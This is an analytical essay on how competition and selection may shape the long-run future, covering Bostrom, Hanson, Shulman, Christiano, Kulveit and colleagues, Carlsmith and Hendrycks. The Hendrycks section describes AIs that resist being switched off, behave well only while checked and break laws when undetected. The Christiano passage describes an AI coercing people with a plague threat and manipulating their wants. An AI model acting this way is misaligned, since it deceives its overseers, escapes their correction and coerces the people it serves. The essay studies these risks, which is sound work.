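Bostrom calls agents of the kind we value "eudaemonic agents", from Aristotle's word for flourishing. In these scenarios they are conscious beings that spend some of their resources on things they enjoy for their own sake. Their rivals are fitness-maximisers, which spend all their resources on spreading.

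Eudaemonic agents can lose to fitness-maximisers even if they are just as capable. Suppose both types earn 10% a year on their capital. The fitness-maximisers reinvest all of it, while the eudaemonic agents spend a tenth of their income on enjoyment, so their capital grows by 9% a year. If the two types start with equal wealth, the eudaemonic agents' share falls to 29% after a century, and after about 760 years the fitness-maximisers are 1,000 times as rich. If digital economies grew by 10% a month instead, the gap would become that large in 63 years.

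After the first century, the eudaemonic agents would still be about 5,500 times as rich as when they started. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted". A type can have a shrinking share of a growing economy, or it can disappear. A shrinking share need not be a disaster, but it can lead to disappearance once growth ends and the types have to compete for a fixed stock of resources.

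The full argument runs as follows:

1. In future conditions, some of what people value will reduce fitness.
2. Agents will differ in how much of it they have, and will pass on the differences.
3. Competition will stay open, so that nobody stops the fitter agents from spreading and the others have nowhere to shelter.
4. Selection will have enough time to work.
5. So the things people value will dwindle, perhaps to nothing.
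6. A world without them would be a terrible loss.
7. So leaving competition open would lead to a terrible loss.

The first four premises are empirical and the sixth is moral. The second is easy to accept for software that people can copy and modify, but the others are less certain.

Bostrom considers a reason to doubt the first premise. Many enjoyable activities may have evolved as costly signals, displays that prove a quality because only those who have it can sustain them. A peacock's tail is the standard example, and wit or skill at dancing may work in a similar way. If agents will always need to impress each other, some play and art could survive. Bostrom replies that advanced minds may find ways to prove their abilities that use fewer resources, and that many costly displays are not worth having. Enjoyment may also make up for the resources it uses if curious or sociable minds do better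 work. And agents that care about flourishing might postpone it until competition is over, an argument other writers have developed.

The time premise looks doubtful for people as they are now. Bostrom points out that humanity is far from evolutionary equilibrium. Many people use contraception and have fewer children than they could support, and human generations are too long for selection to have caught up with such recent changes. Uploads could copy themselves far faster than humans can reproduce, so they might reach an equilibrium that humans never would.

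### One authority at the top

The remaining premise is that competition stays open, and Bostrom proposes making it false. Trying to prevent fitness-maximisers from arising, for instance by checking every copy of a mind for errors, might not be enough, because a few that slipped through could multiply. He therefore suggests changing which agents are fittest, by taxing pure fitness-maximisers or subsidising eudaemonic agents. In the example above, a 10% tax on the fitness-maximisers' income would cut their growth to 9% and end their advantage.

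A single country could not do this safely, because its economy would fall behind those of countries without the tax. The same competition would then take place between countries. Bostrom concludes that the remedy requires a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top, able to prevent competition it doesn't want.

One objection is that a singleton could have bad values and make them permanent. In a later article, *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom concedes that if a singleton goes wrong, a whole civilisation goes wrong with it. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of a global totalitarian state. Its rulers would have no foreign examples of a better way of life, and no rivals to fall behind if they let science and the economy stagnate. Caplan thinks stagnation could make them safer, since "Avoid all change"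 is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

A singleton might also lose the ability to adapt. Assadi cites Robin Hanson's worry that a world government would "rot" without competition, as ageing organisms, firms and legal systems seem to. In The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, Hanson warns that civilisation is already becoming less adaptive, and that unless it changes course radically, a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. The comparison with biology is reasonable up to a point, since Lenski's bacteria lost some of their unused antibiotic resistance, and a government without rivals would face little selection for competence.

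Bostrom answers that a singleton need not be uniform or oppressive. It could be a democratic world government, a well-designed AI, or even a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. It could contain many independent groups with different ways of life, as long as it blocked the few kinds of competition that would destroy them. A singleton is therefore compatible with variety, but a real one might not protect it, because the power to suppress harmful competition could also be used to suppress reform.

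In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a looser alternative, in which a civilisation spread across many planets has markets, democracy and a hierarchy of federations. Federations that cover more territory have weaker rules, and large parts of the civilisation would agree only on what they need to keep the peace. This would be close to the tolerant singleton Bostrom describes if some institution could enforce that agreement everywhere. Otherwise, the third premise would still hold between the federations.

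### Assadi on futures that nobody chose

Assadi asks a broader question than Bostrom. He defines an evolutionary future as one where competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. It qualifies only if the actors who were dominant beforehand would not have agreed to it, which excludes elections and markets that people set up on purpose.

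Bostrom's main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food per acre than hunter-gatherers, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than the people they displaced. Farming spread because it made communities better at holding territory, and nobody was in a position to decide whether it should spread.

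An evolutionary future could come about either because a set of practices becomes permanently advantageous once technology stops changing, or because competition changes what agents want so that they no longer wish to stop competition. Assadi imagines digital minds evolving to be better workers, with more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. Joyful and fearful workers would be equally competitive if they produced the same output, but the two outcomes are very different morally.

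Assadi acknowledges that competition often seems weak today. Many countries, for instance, survive despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which he thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage. He gives two reasons why competition may not stay weak. If there is a limit to the wealth that people can extract from fixed resources, population growth might eventually bring incomes back to subsistence. And if technological progress slows, the best practices for each era will have time to take over before the next begins, which they don't now because technology changes so quickly.

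He sees three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future:

- **A world government** could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. There has never been one, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable.
- **Strong coordination** could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, agreed to limit licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot a day, policing the system themselves. Rivals might one day build "treaty bots" to enforce their agreements. But in a 2015 contest, programmers wrote innocent-looking code for verifying nuclear disarmament that secretly let one side cheat, so jointly built machines may not be trustworthy.
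- **A strong defensive advantage** would let groups ignore their competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will isolate groups of galaxies from each other in a similar way.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability must be at least

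$$P(\text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } C \mid \text{no } W) \times P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W, \text{no } C)$$

where $W$ is a world government, $C$ is strong coordination and $D$ is a strong defensive advantage. Assadi doesn't propose any numbers. With illustrative values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the result is about 34%. If there is also a 10% chance that humanity goes extinct first, it falls to 30%.

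Assadi concludes that only someone very confident that at least one condition will hold can dismiss the possibility. That is right, but the confidence could come from several moderate beliefs. Somebody who gave each condition an 80% chance of holding, even after the earlier ones had failed, would put the chance of them all failing at 0.8%. Those 80% chances may be too high, since whatever prevented a world government might prevent coordination too. The formula also depends on the assumption of inevitability. Some countries tolerate costly policies for centuries, which suggests that competition can be too weak to decide everything, at least for a while.

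Assadi leaves open whether such a future would be a catastrophe. He uses Allan Dafoe's term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential. By that standard, a future full of fairly happy beings could still be a catastrophe if a far better one had been possible. Assadi adds that if competition leaves little room for human decisions, deciding to stop value erosion may not achieve much. He considers coordination a more promising goal than world government, which risks tyranny.

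### Disempowerment without self-copying AI

Bostrom's agents copy themselves, but similar pressures could arise without copying. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to firms, states and cultures. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well today largely because they depend on human work and judgement. If AI replaces that work and judgement, people could lose their influence without any AI system trying to seize power.

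Firms produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because firms need their labour. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Kulveit and colleagues expect that firms which insist on close human oversight will lose to those that let AI decide. As firms needed less human labour, wages would fall, people would have less to spend, and a growing share of production would serve other purposes.

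States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Automated police and armies would also weaken two traditional checks on rulers: the threat of revolt and the chance that soldiers will refuse an order.

They model culture as an evolutionary process in which ideas and practices compete to spread. A harmful ideology can do well for a time, but it tends to die out if it ruins its believers. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could keep the ideology going. An early hint of this was "Sydney", a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour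 in a model from another company.

To apply the Price equation here, we can treat how well an institution serves people as the trait. Today this trait often covaries positively with the institution's success, because a state with healthy, educated citizens is richer and stronger. AI could reduce that covariance to zero, so that selection no longer protected people's interests, or make it negative, so that institutions succeeded by neglecting people. Selection would probably not be the only cause of change, though. Existing firms can adopt AI without being replaced, which belongs in the transmission term, and the fear of being replaced gives them a reason to do so.

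Kulveit and colleagues also explain why people might fail to stop the process even if they noticed it. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them, and companies could use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. As with Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted", people might stay comfortable while losing relative influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food.

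### Whether people would push back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this scenario as technologically deterministic. He writes that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risks worse, and imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of AI could produce protests, new coalitions and abrupt changes of policy before the technology arrives. Jedlička expects futures that branch and reverse instead of following one path.

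He is right that the scenario includes little about political conflict, though Kulveit and colleagues discuss countermeasures and argue that they could backfire. Conflict also makes the outcome harder to predict without making it better. Protesters have power while they can still withdraw their labour, but they would lose that power once AI could replace them, so it would matter a great deal when they protested.

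Goldstein and Salib make a different criticism, which also applies to Bostrom's warnings. They compare this literature to Karl Marx, who correctly identified falling wages and the concentration of capital as dangers of industrialisation but wrongly predicted that they would end in crisis. Markets and democracy prevented that outcome. The American government broke up Standard Oil, which had dominated its industry. Elected governments built welfare states, and wages are now far higher than in Marx's day.

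Kulveit and colleagues can reply that industrial workers won those gains when employers needed their labour and states needed their sons as soldiers. If that was the cause, the precedent offers little reassurance for a time when neither is needed, unless democratic institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Oil-rich Norway has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens and needs their work. Goldstein and Salib expect that existing institutions would need new rules, perhaps radically new ones, for problems such as AI voters that can easily make more of themselves.

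## The reply that patient agents of any values can compete

Bostrom's uploads fall behind because they spend part of their income on enjoyment while their rivals reinvest everything. Several writers have answered that agents with good values could also reinvest everything and enjoy the results once the competition is over. Selection would then favour patience, which is compatible with almost any values. Much of the debate concerns the colonisation of space, where a race might last long enough for a tiny handicap to decide the outcome.

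### Hanson's wildfire

Some astronomers have argued that selection would fill the galaxy with good civilisations. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) quotes Michael Papagiannis, who thought only civilisations that gave up material growth would survive, leaving the galaxy to "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Carl Sagan and William Newman expected aggressive civilisations to destroy themselves with their own weapons before they could spread far. Hanson thought such arguments relied too much on intuition, and built an economic model to predict which colonists would reach new stars first.

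In the model, "seeds" fly to "oases" such as stars, grow there and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. Colonies act independently, and their values vary or can change. Suppose that an average of two seeds from each frontier oasis survived to found new colonies. Colonists who launched earlier or flew farther would lose some of that surplus but pull ahead of the rest, and their descendants would become the new frontier. The process stops only when colonists have traded the whole surplus for speed and an average of one seed per oasis survives.

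Such colonists would use enormous resources to gain small advantages. Hanson calculates that if seeds die at a constant rate in flight, a trillion plain seeds are as effective as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. He compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind try to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. The frontier ends up occupied by those who do what it takes to stay there, whatever the first colonists cared about.

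Small costs matter in such a race because growth compounds. If two civilisations start with equal wealth and one grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster, the ratio of their wealth after $t$ years is

$$e^{0.001t}$$

Suppose two civilisations start with equal wealth, and one gives up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth for music and leisure. The other will be 2.7 times as rich after 1,000 years and about 22,000 times as rich after 10,000, by which time the slower-growing civilisation's share of all wealth will have fallen from half to less than 0.005%.

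*Space races* points out that Hanson's conclusion requires many generations, because selection has little to act on if colonists settle distant places directly. Crossing a billion light-years takes 10 million generations in hops of 100 light-years, but only 100 generations in hops of 10 million light-years. The conclusion also requires that colonists don't coordinate. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that the mix of "personalities" among our descendants, from reckless exploiters to careful conservers, depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

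### Racing first and enjoying later

The researcher Carl Shulman accepted that there might be a race but doubted that good values would be much of a handicap. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could race at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then start producing happiness.

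A self-copying probe would already have to carry an AI system, star maps and a library of technology. An instruction to eventually produce welfare might add a billionth to that information, which would be a small part of the probe. Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow travel by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, or less than four days at the speed of light. Random variation in the distances between stars would matter more.

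In an infinite universe even that penalty would eventually be decisive, because the faster civilisation would surround the slower one. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has a limit. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose that the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, that neither obstructs the other and that nothing more than 10 billion light-years away is reachable. The slower civilisation then gets first to the following share of the accessible space:

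| Speed penalty | Share for the slower civilisation |
|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 50% |
| One part in 10 billion | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 12.5% |
| One part in 100 million | 0.01% |

The penalty could exceed Shulman's figure and still be small, but if it were 1,000 times as large, the Eudaimonians would lose three quarters of their share. His figure also assumes that good values add only an instruction to a probe. If the Eudaimonians spent a century debating what kind of future they wanted before launching anything, fast Locusts from 10 light-years away would arrive before they finished.

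Hanson agreed that patient colonists could control a large fraction of the resources that survive the race, provided that they first compete as aggressively as everyone else, but he added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. His model leaves room for other values. It predicts that colonists who fall behind will hurry to catch up to the extent that they keep their ancestors' preferences, but an ancestor might have followed the rule "race while racing helps, then build good lives". A colonist who follows that rule acts just like a Locust at the frontier, so selection there can't favour one over the other.

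One reader worried that a probe that ran out of energy during the race might experience something like starvation. Shulman replied that probes would consist mostly of fuel, propulsion and shielding, with little room for computation. He thought that even if their experiences were as bad as possible, the happy lives later supported by far larger resources would outweigh them.

### Selection for patience

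In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano extended the argument from space to competition in general. He wrote that evolution "does not actually seem to favor self-interest at all". Anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and fend off attackers. Somebody who wants to fill the universe with happy people will begin by expanding, because otherwise a rival who wants to fill it with copies of himself would expand unchecked. The rival will begin the same way. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between their values and their success would be zero.

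Evolution hasn't worked like this so far, and Christiano gives two reasons. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so they reproduce because of their drives rather than because they have worked out that reproducing serves a distant goal. People also can't reliably pass on their values. Children form values of their own, and a foundation's values slowly drift towards those of the people it can hire. Machines that could plan over long periods and choose their successors' values would have neither limitation.

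Selection would then favour patience. Investors who wait end up with more of the wealth, people who care about later generations may have more children, and a political movement that cares about government in 100 years will try to shape it instead of winning today. Christiano concludes that if selection works efficiently, those who already care about the world 1,000 years from now will have most of the influence over it. He expects desires about one's own near future to fade, and most of what remains to resemble the moral views people profess. He guesses that a world based on humanity's combined long-term preferences might be 10 times worse than one based on his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse.

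But patience isn't the same as kindness. Someone who gives away her savings to feed hungry people this year loses influence to someone who invests hers, just as a gambler does. Patient people may also have cruel aims, since a dynasty or a religious sect can plan for centuries. Christiano admits that his impression of what forward-looking people want comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

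A reader of *Why might the future be good?* objected that much more evolution might happen before people built far-sighted systems that preserve their values, and that such systems might be too inefficient to survive among cruder competitors. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance that people would handle the problem above 50%, but not at 90%.

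In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), he applied the idea to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", which they can decide how to use later. If people control 99% of the world's resources and the AI system controls 1%, they could form 99 groups that each do as well as the system. By symmetry, people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

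Those groups would use their own AI systems, so the argument doesn't require people to outwork machines. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* A parent who hires a security guard supplies the values, and the guard supplies the labour. Carlsmith expects human labour to become uncompetitive eventually, but human values could still compete if people had AI systems that faithfully served them.

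Christiano doesn't think the strategy-stealing assumption is strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail, but considers it a good enough approximation to start from. His arguments and Shulman's depend on four conditions:

- Secure property: patient agents can hold what they gather at a moderate cost.
- Faithful copying: an agent's successors still want what it wanted.
- No advantage in ruthlessness: decent agents can match every effective strategy, or stop others from using it.
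- An end to the race: at some point it becomes safe to spend.

### Holding on to what one has

Suppose Eudaimonians and Locusts each hold 100 units of resources, and the Locusts put all of theirs into weapons. If one unit of defence stops ten units of attack, the Eudaimonians need 10 units for defence and can use the other 90 for good lives. If one unit of defence stops only one unit of attack, they need all 100 for defence and have nothing left for good lives.

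Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders. He accepted that the need for defence might disrupt very long-term plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years, but said a civilisation could at least use up its resources quickly. Carlsmith is surprised that so many people tell him they are confident space warfare favours the defender. One reader of his talk put the chance at about 80%, and estimated that leaving Locusts alone would therefore lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Nobody has experience of such wars, so these figures are little more than educated guesses.

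People are easier to hurt than machines. Christiano notes that an AI system that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. People are also vulnerable to persuasion. If an AI system serves "whatever Paul wants", an opponent need only change what Paul wants. People could isolate themselves from anyone who might manipulate them, but many would find that too great a sacrifice.

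### Copying values

Faithful copying is much easier with digital storage than in biology. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of an error at a particular point, a majority vote among three independent copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a vote among five about 0.001%. Shulman relied on this kind of error correction to keep mutant Locusts from arising among the Eudaimonians' probes.

But copying an instruction perfectly doesn't guarantee a stable goal, because a mind that learns may come to interpret the instruction differently. Carlsmith also sees pressure towards valuing power for its own sake. An agent that gathers resources as a means to other goals may start to want them for themselves, which may make it more competitive. Agents that don't mind what their successors want have a further advantage, because they don't use resources to keep goals from changing.

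People may be able to fix their values deliberately. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI may change society, describes such a future in *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. People could choose their own beliefs and preferences, so a religious zealot could make himself permanently certain of his faith, and an extremist could make his loyalty to a party irrevocable. The example shows that copying values faithfully protects fanaticism as well as compassion. It also suggests that people who want to keep learning what is good may be harder to copy faithfully than people who are sure they already know.

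### Whether ruthlessness pays

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that writers about competition often confuse. The first is a negative-sum race, in which every party would prefer another outcome. Two civilisations that each want resources for something, whether happy lives or paperclips, would both gain from an agreement not to burn galaxies for speed. They may fail to reach one, but they share an interest in trying. The second problem is locusts, which have no such interest because they want only to expand and consume as fast as possible.

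Suppose that burning a galaxy for fuel makes an expanding civilisation 1% faster. On the assumptions behind the table above, Eudaimonians who refused to do it would arrive first only within a region about 1,000 light-years across. If they burned galaxies as the Locusts do, they would keep their share of the territory but lose some of what they wanted it for, because less of it would be left to enjoy.

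Other strategies are harder to imitate. Carlsmith's examples include lying, stealing, exploitation and tyranny, which may work for agents that don't mind using them. Agents that don't stop to reflect may also move faster, even if they would regret their choices if they did. Christiano describes a group with 1% of the world's power that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. The other 99% can't copy the threat if they care about the world. But he points out that a majority can often stop a minority from using a strategy instead of having to copy it.

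The success of liberal societies is somewhat reassuring, but it may not last. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers the possibility that liberal values spread because societies that held them tended to do better economically. If that is the reason, the trend may end once AI has made human labour worthless. Carlsmith adds that roughly a century of evidence is a weak basis for judging which of all possible political systems is the most competitive.

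He also concedes that the Locusts are a slightly unfair test, because he chose their values to exploit the weakness he was describing. Many bad agents would have scruples, vulnerabilities or tastes that use up resources. The assumption can also fail in ways that favour good values, and even if some conceivable agent would beat agents with good values, it may never exist.

### When the race ends

If the race never ends, Eudaimonians who imitate Locusts will imitate them forever, and their good intentions will never benefit anyone. Shulman answers that burning the most distant accessible galaxies would achieve nothing, because there are no further ones to seed. These outer regions also matter most, because volume grows with the cube of distance, so about half of a sphere's volume lies in the outer 21% of its radius. Eudaimonians could burn everything they had colonised before reaching that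 outer region and still have half the territory intact.

Other civilisations may upset this plan. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith agrees that a civilisation that had suppressed its own competitiveness might lose to one that hadn't. But he thinks the simplest explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare, and he wouldn't be surprised if nobody else were within reach.

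Competition on Earth has no such natural end point, so a patient investor must decide for herself when to stop saving. If she stops earlier than her rivals, she loses influence. Christiano gives an example in which AI systems with 1% of resources devote everything to the long-run future, while people devote only a tenth of theirs. The AI systems would then have about 9% of long-run influence. He thinks this would be a one-time advantage rather than one that keeps growing, and that the majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

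### Many values side by side

If all four conditions held, selection would remove impatient agents but leave many value systems in roughly their starting proportions, because none of the patient systems would have an advantage over the others. A value system that lost ground by bad luck would have nothing to bring it back, unlike the main types of bacteria in the still vials, each of which could spread when it was rare.

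Bad values would survive along with good ones. Shulman described an even split between Eudaimonians and Locusts as potentially half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly. This is true if the Locusts' half contains neither happiness nor suffering. If it contains as much suffering as the other half contains happiness, the total is zero. At the same rates, a 60 to 40 split in the Eudaimonians' favour would achieve a fifth of what a monopoly would. So if total welfare is what matters, the survival of many value systems isn't a success in itself.

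Even well-meaning groups may want incompatible things. People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Forethought expects this agreement to weaken as technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more directly. One group might turn itself into something like undifferentiated bliss, while another might create beings with elaborate preferences and satisfy them. The essay compares moral reflection to walking, in that two people who leave the same spot must still be close after 10 metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

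The essay belongs to *Better Futures*, a series by MacAskill (2025) on improving the future beyond ensuring survival. It holds that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and that partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely way to reach one. Suppose one group wants as many happy minds as possible and another wants to preserve untouched worlds. The first could take the regions richest in energy and leave the second the most interesting planets, and both could do better than if they split every region equally. MacAskill once estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in the essay raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

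Trade of this kind offers little protection against Locusts, who want to consume the resources that others would want to keep. Carlsmith therefore concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least to stop Locust-like values from gaining power. This alarms him for much the same reasons that critics distrust Bostrom's singleton. He also warns against assuming that a world of Locusts would be worthless. Its inhabitants might need to be intelligent, intelligence might bring consciousness, and constant adaptation might produce something as varied as an ecosystem. But he thinks such a world could also be very bad, with war and suffering on a vast scale.

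If selection is neutral among patient agents, the values that people and AI systems have when faithful copying begins will matter a great deal, because later competition won't correct them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

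## Hendrycks's argument that selection will favour selfish AIs

Christiano and Shulman thought that selection might be neutral between good and bad values, provided that the agents who hold them are patient. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects it to favour bad ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will spread AI systems that are selfish towards people, and that this could cause humanity to lose control of its future. Because his argument concerns commercial and military products, it would apply much sooner than one about a race to colonise other star systems.

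### From competition to selfishness

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some agents will spread more than others.
4. Competition will be so intense that it, rather than the wishes of designers, largely decides which traits spread.
5. Traits that help an AI to spread will often do so at people's expense.
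6. So the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish.

The first three premises are Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, and they are easy to accept. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so they will train or adjust different systems. Developers reuse designs, data and training methods, so even a system trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. Users also switch from some products to others, as they did from Internet Explorer to Chrome. However, today's language models are similar to one another, which limits selection because it depends on differences between systems.

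Hendrycks supports the fourth premise with a story about a company that uses AI. At first, staff check the AI's work carefully. After months or years without a serious error they stop, because checking costs money. The company then gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do the same lose business to competitors that do. Armed forces face similar pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons if they use them, but are certain to lose if only the enemy does. They might accept the 10% risk, although both sides would be safer if neither used the weapons.

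He also expects AI to evolve quickly. As calculated earlier, a type with a 1% advantage per generation takes about 700 generations to go from equal numbers to a lead of 1,000 to 1. That is 58 years with a new generation every month and 29 days with a new generation every hour. But speed only makes an existing advantage take effect sooner, so the argument still needs its fifth premise to show that selfish traits have an advantage.

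Hendrycks's main reason for expecting selection to favour selfish AIs is that moral constraints limit what an AI can do. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that an AI with the rule "never break the law" can do, and can also break the law for profit when it expects to go undetected. Systems also spread more if they seem useful, even if they aren't, and last longer if they are hard to switch off. Tests may not remove these traits, because a capable AI might behave well only while somebody is checking. Volkswagen similarly installed software that cut its cars' emissions during tests but not on the road.

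The point about options holds for an AI that never misjudges its chances of getting caught. A real AI would make mistakes, and its owner might have to pay for them. Some buyers would therefore pay more for an AI that reliably obeys the law, just as many employers prefer staff they don't need to watch. Scruples could help a system spread where owners are liable for what it does, but hinder it where they aren't.

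### Selfish behaviour without selfish motives

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often to the detriment of others. Lecture slides with the same title as the paper (Hendrycks 2024) define the word as "egoistic+nepotistic", so it includes favouring one's kin. A lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, because their mother is then ready to mate sooner and he can father more cubs. He need not intend this result. An AI that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed also behaves selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person.

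In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks and his co-authors describe selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of their examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, which gives people less control over their inner workings.

This definition avoids speculation about what AIs want, but it is so broad that it weakens the conclusion. Even a power loom that put weavers out of work would count as selfish. It is much easier to show that competition spreads machines that replace workers than that it spreads machines that lie to their owners or resist being switched off. Replacing workers could still endanger people in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe, but that is a different danger from deception. In the Price equation, each trait has its own covariance with success, so a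 forecast that one of these traits will spread needs evidence about that trait.

Hendrycks doesn't think the winners would deserve to win. He finds the views of those who welcome succession, such as Sutton, "deeply alarming", and he argues that unchecked selection would be bad for AIs too. Arms races waste resources and cause suffering, often without leaving anyone better off. Universal altruism would be better for everyone but unstable, because the first few agents to exploit it do better than the rest.

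### Whether cooperation would extend to people

Animals often help each other, so selection doesn't always produce selfishness. Hendrycks considers the main ways cooperation evolves and argues that most would fail to protect people, or would even unite AIs against them.

**Kinship.** By Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost ($rb > c$). Suppose that a gazelle that sees a lion can warn ten others, but doing so draws attention to itself. The warning reduces its own expected offspring by 0.2 and increases each of the others' by 0.1, so the total benefit is 1. The habit of giving warnings spreads if the others are half-siblings ($r = 0.25$, so $rb = 0.25$), but dies out if they are cousins ($r = 0.125$, so $rb = 0.125$).

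Hendrycks argues that AIs have no such kinship with people, but plenty with one another, so kin selection would make them nepotistic. The first part is right, because $r$ is zero whichever side does the helping. (He states the rule backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, but his conclusion doesn't depend on this.)

The second part is less convincing because $r$ measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same inherited trait, not how similar the two are overall. Two copies of one model can be close kin in this sense, so selection could favour a copy that sacrifices itself for another. But a rival company's model is a competitor, however similar its design. Kin selection would therefore lead each family of models to favour itself, rather than lead AIs in general to side against people.

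**Reciprocity.** An animal may also help another that is likely to help it in return. If the helper gives up 1 unit and has an 80% chance of being helped back, the returned help must be worth more than 1.25 units for the helper to gain on average. Hendrycks expects reciprocity to protect people only while they have something to offer. He points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens, and thinks far more capable AIs would have as little reason to cooperate with us.

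How much an AI gains from people's goodwill depends less on how intelligent people are than on what they control. At present they own the data centres, supply the electricity and decide which systems to run, so an AI has a lot to gain. Even a much more intelligent AI would still benefit from their goodwill as long as they kept that control. Hendrycks's argument is therefore a good reason for people not to give up control, but it doesn't show that they will give it up.

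Reputation works in a similar way, except that third parties provide the reward. Hendrycks expects AIs to care about their reputations with one another but not with people. They might still treat people well if other AIs took that as evidence of how they treat partners in general.

**Group selection.** Groups of helpers can outgrow groups of selfish individuals. Suppose two groups have 100 members each, with 80 helpers in the first and 20 in the second. A selfish member leaves $1 + 2x$ offspring, where $x$ is the share of helpers in its group, and a helper leaves 0.2 fewer.

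| | Helpers before | Helpers after one generation |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 of 100 (80%) | 192 of 244 (79%) |
| Second group | 20 of 100 (20%) | 24 of 136 (18%) |
| Both groups | 100 of 200 (50%) | 216 of 380 (57%) |

Helpers' share of the total population rises even as their share of each group falls, because the first group grows faster. This can't continue for ever unless new groups keep forming, since the selfish members would eventually take over both groups.

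Hendrycks objects that groups of AIs would do better without people unless people added something. He also warns that group selection makes members kinder to one another but harsher to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack other troops. Both points are fair, but people could add something to a group without being good at its work. If the law required a human director to approve a company's major decisions, a group of AIs could not lawfully run a company without one.

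Hendrycks finds enforcement more promising. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that human societies limit bullying because weaker members band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Hendrycks proposes an AI "Leviathan", a coalition of AIs and people that would restrain selfish AIs in the same way.

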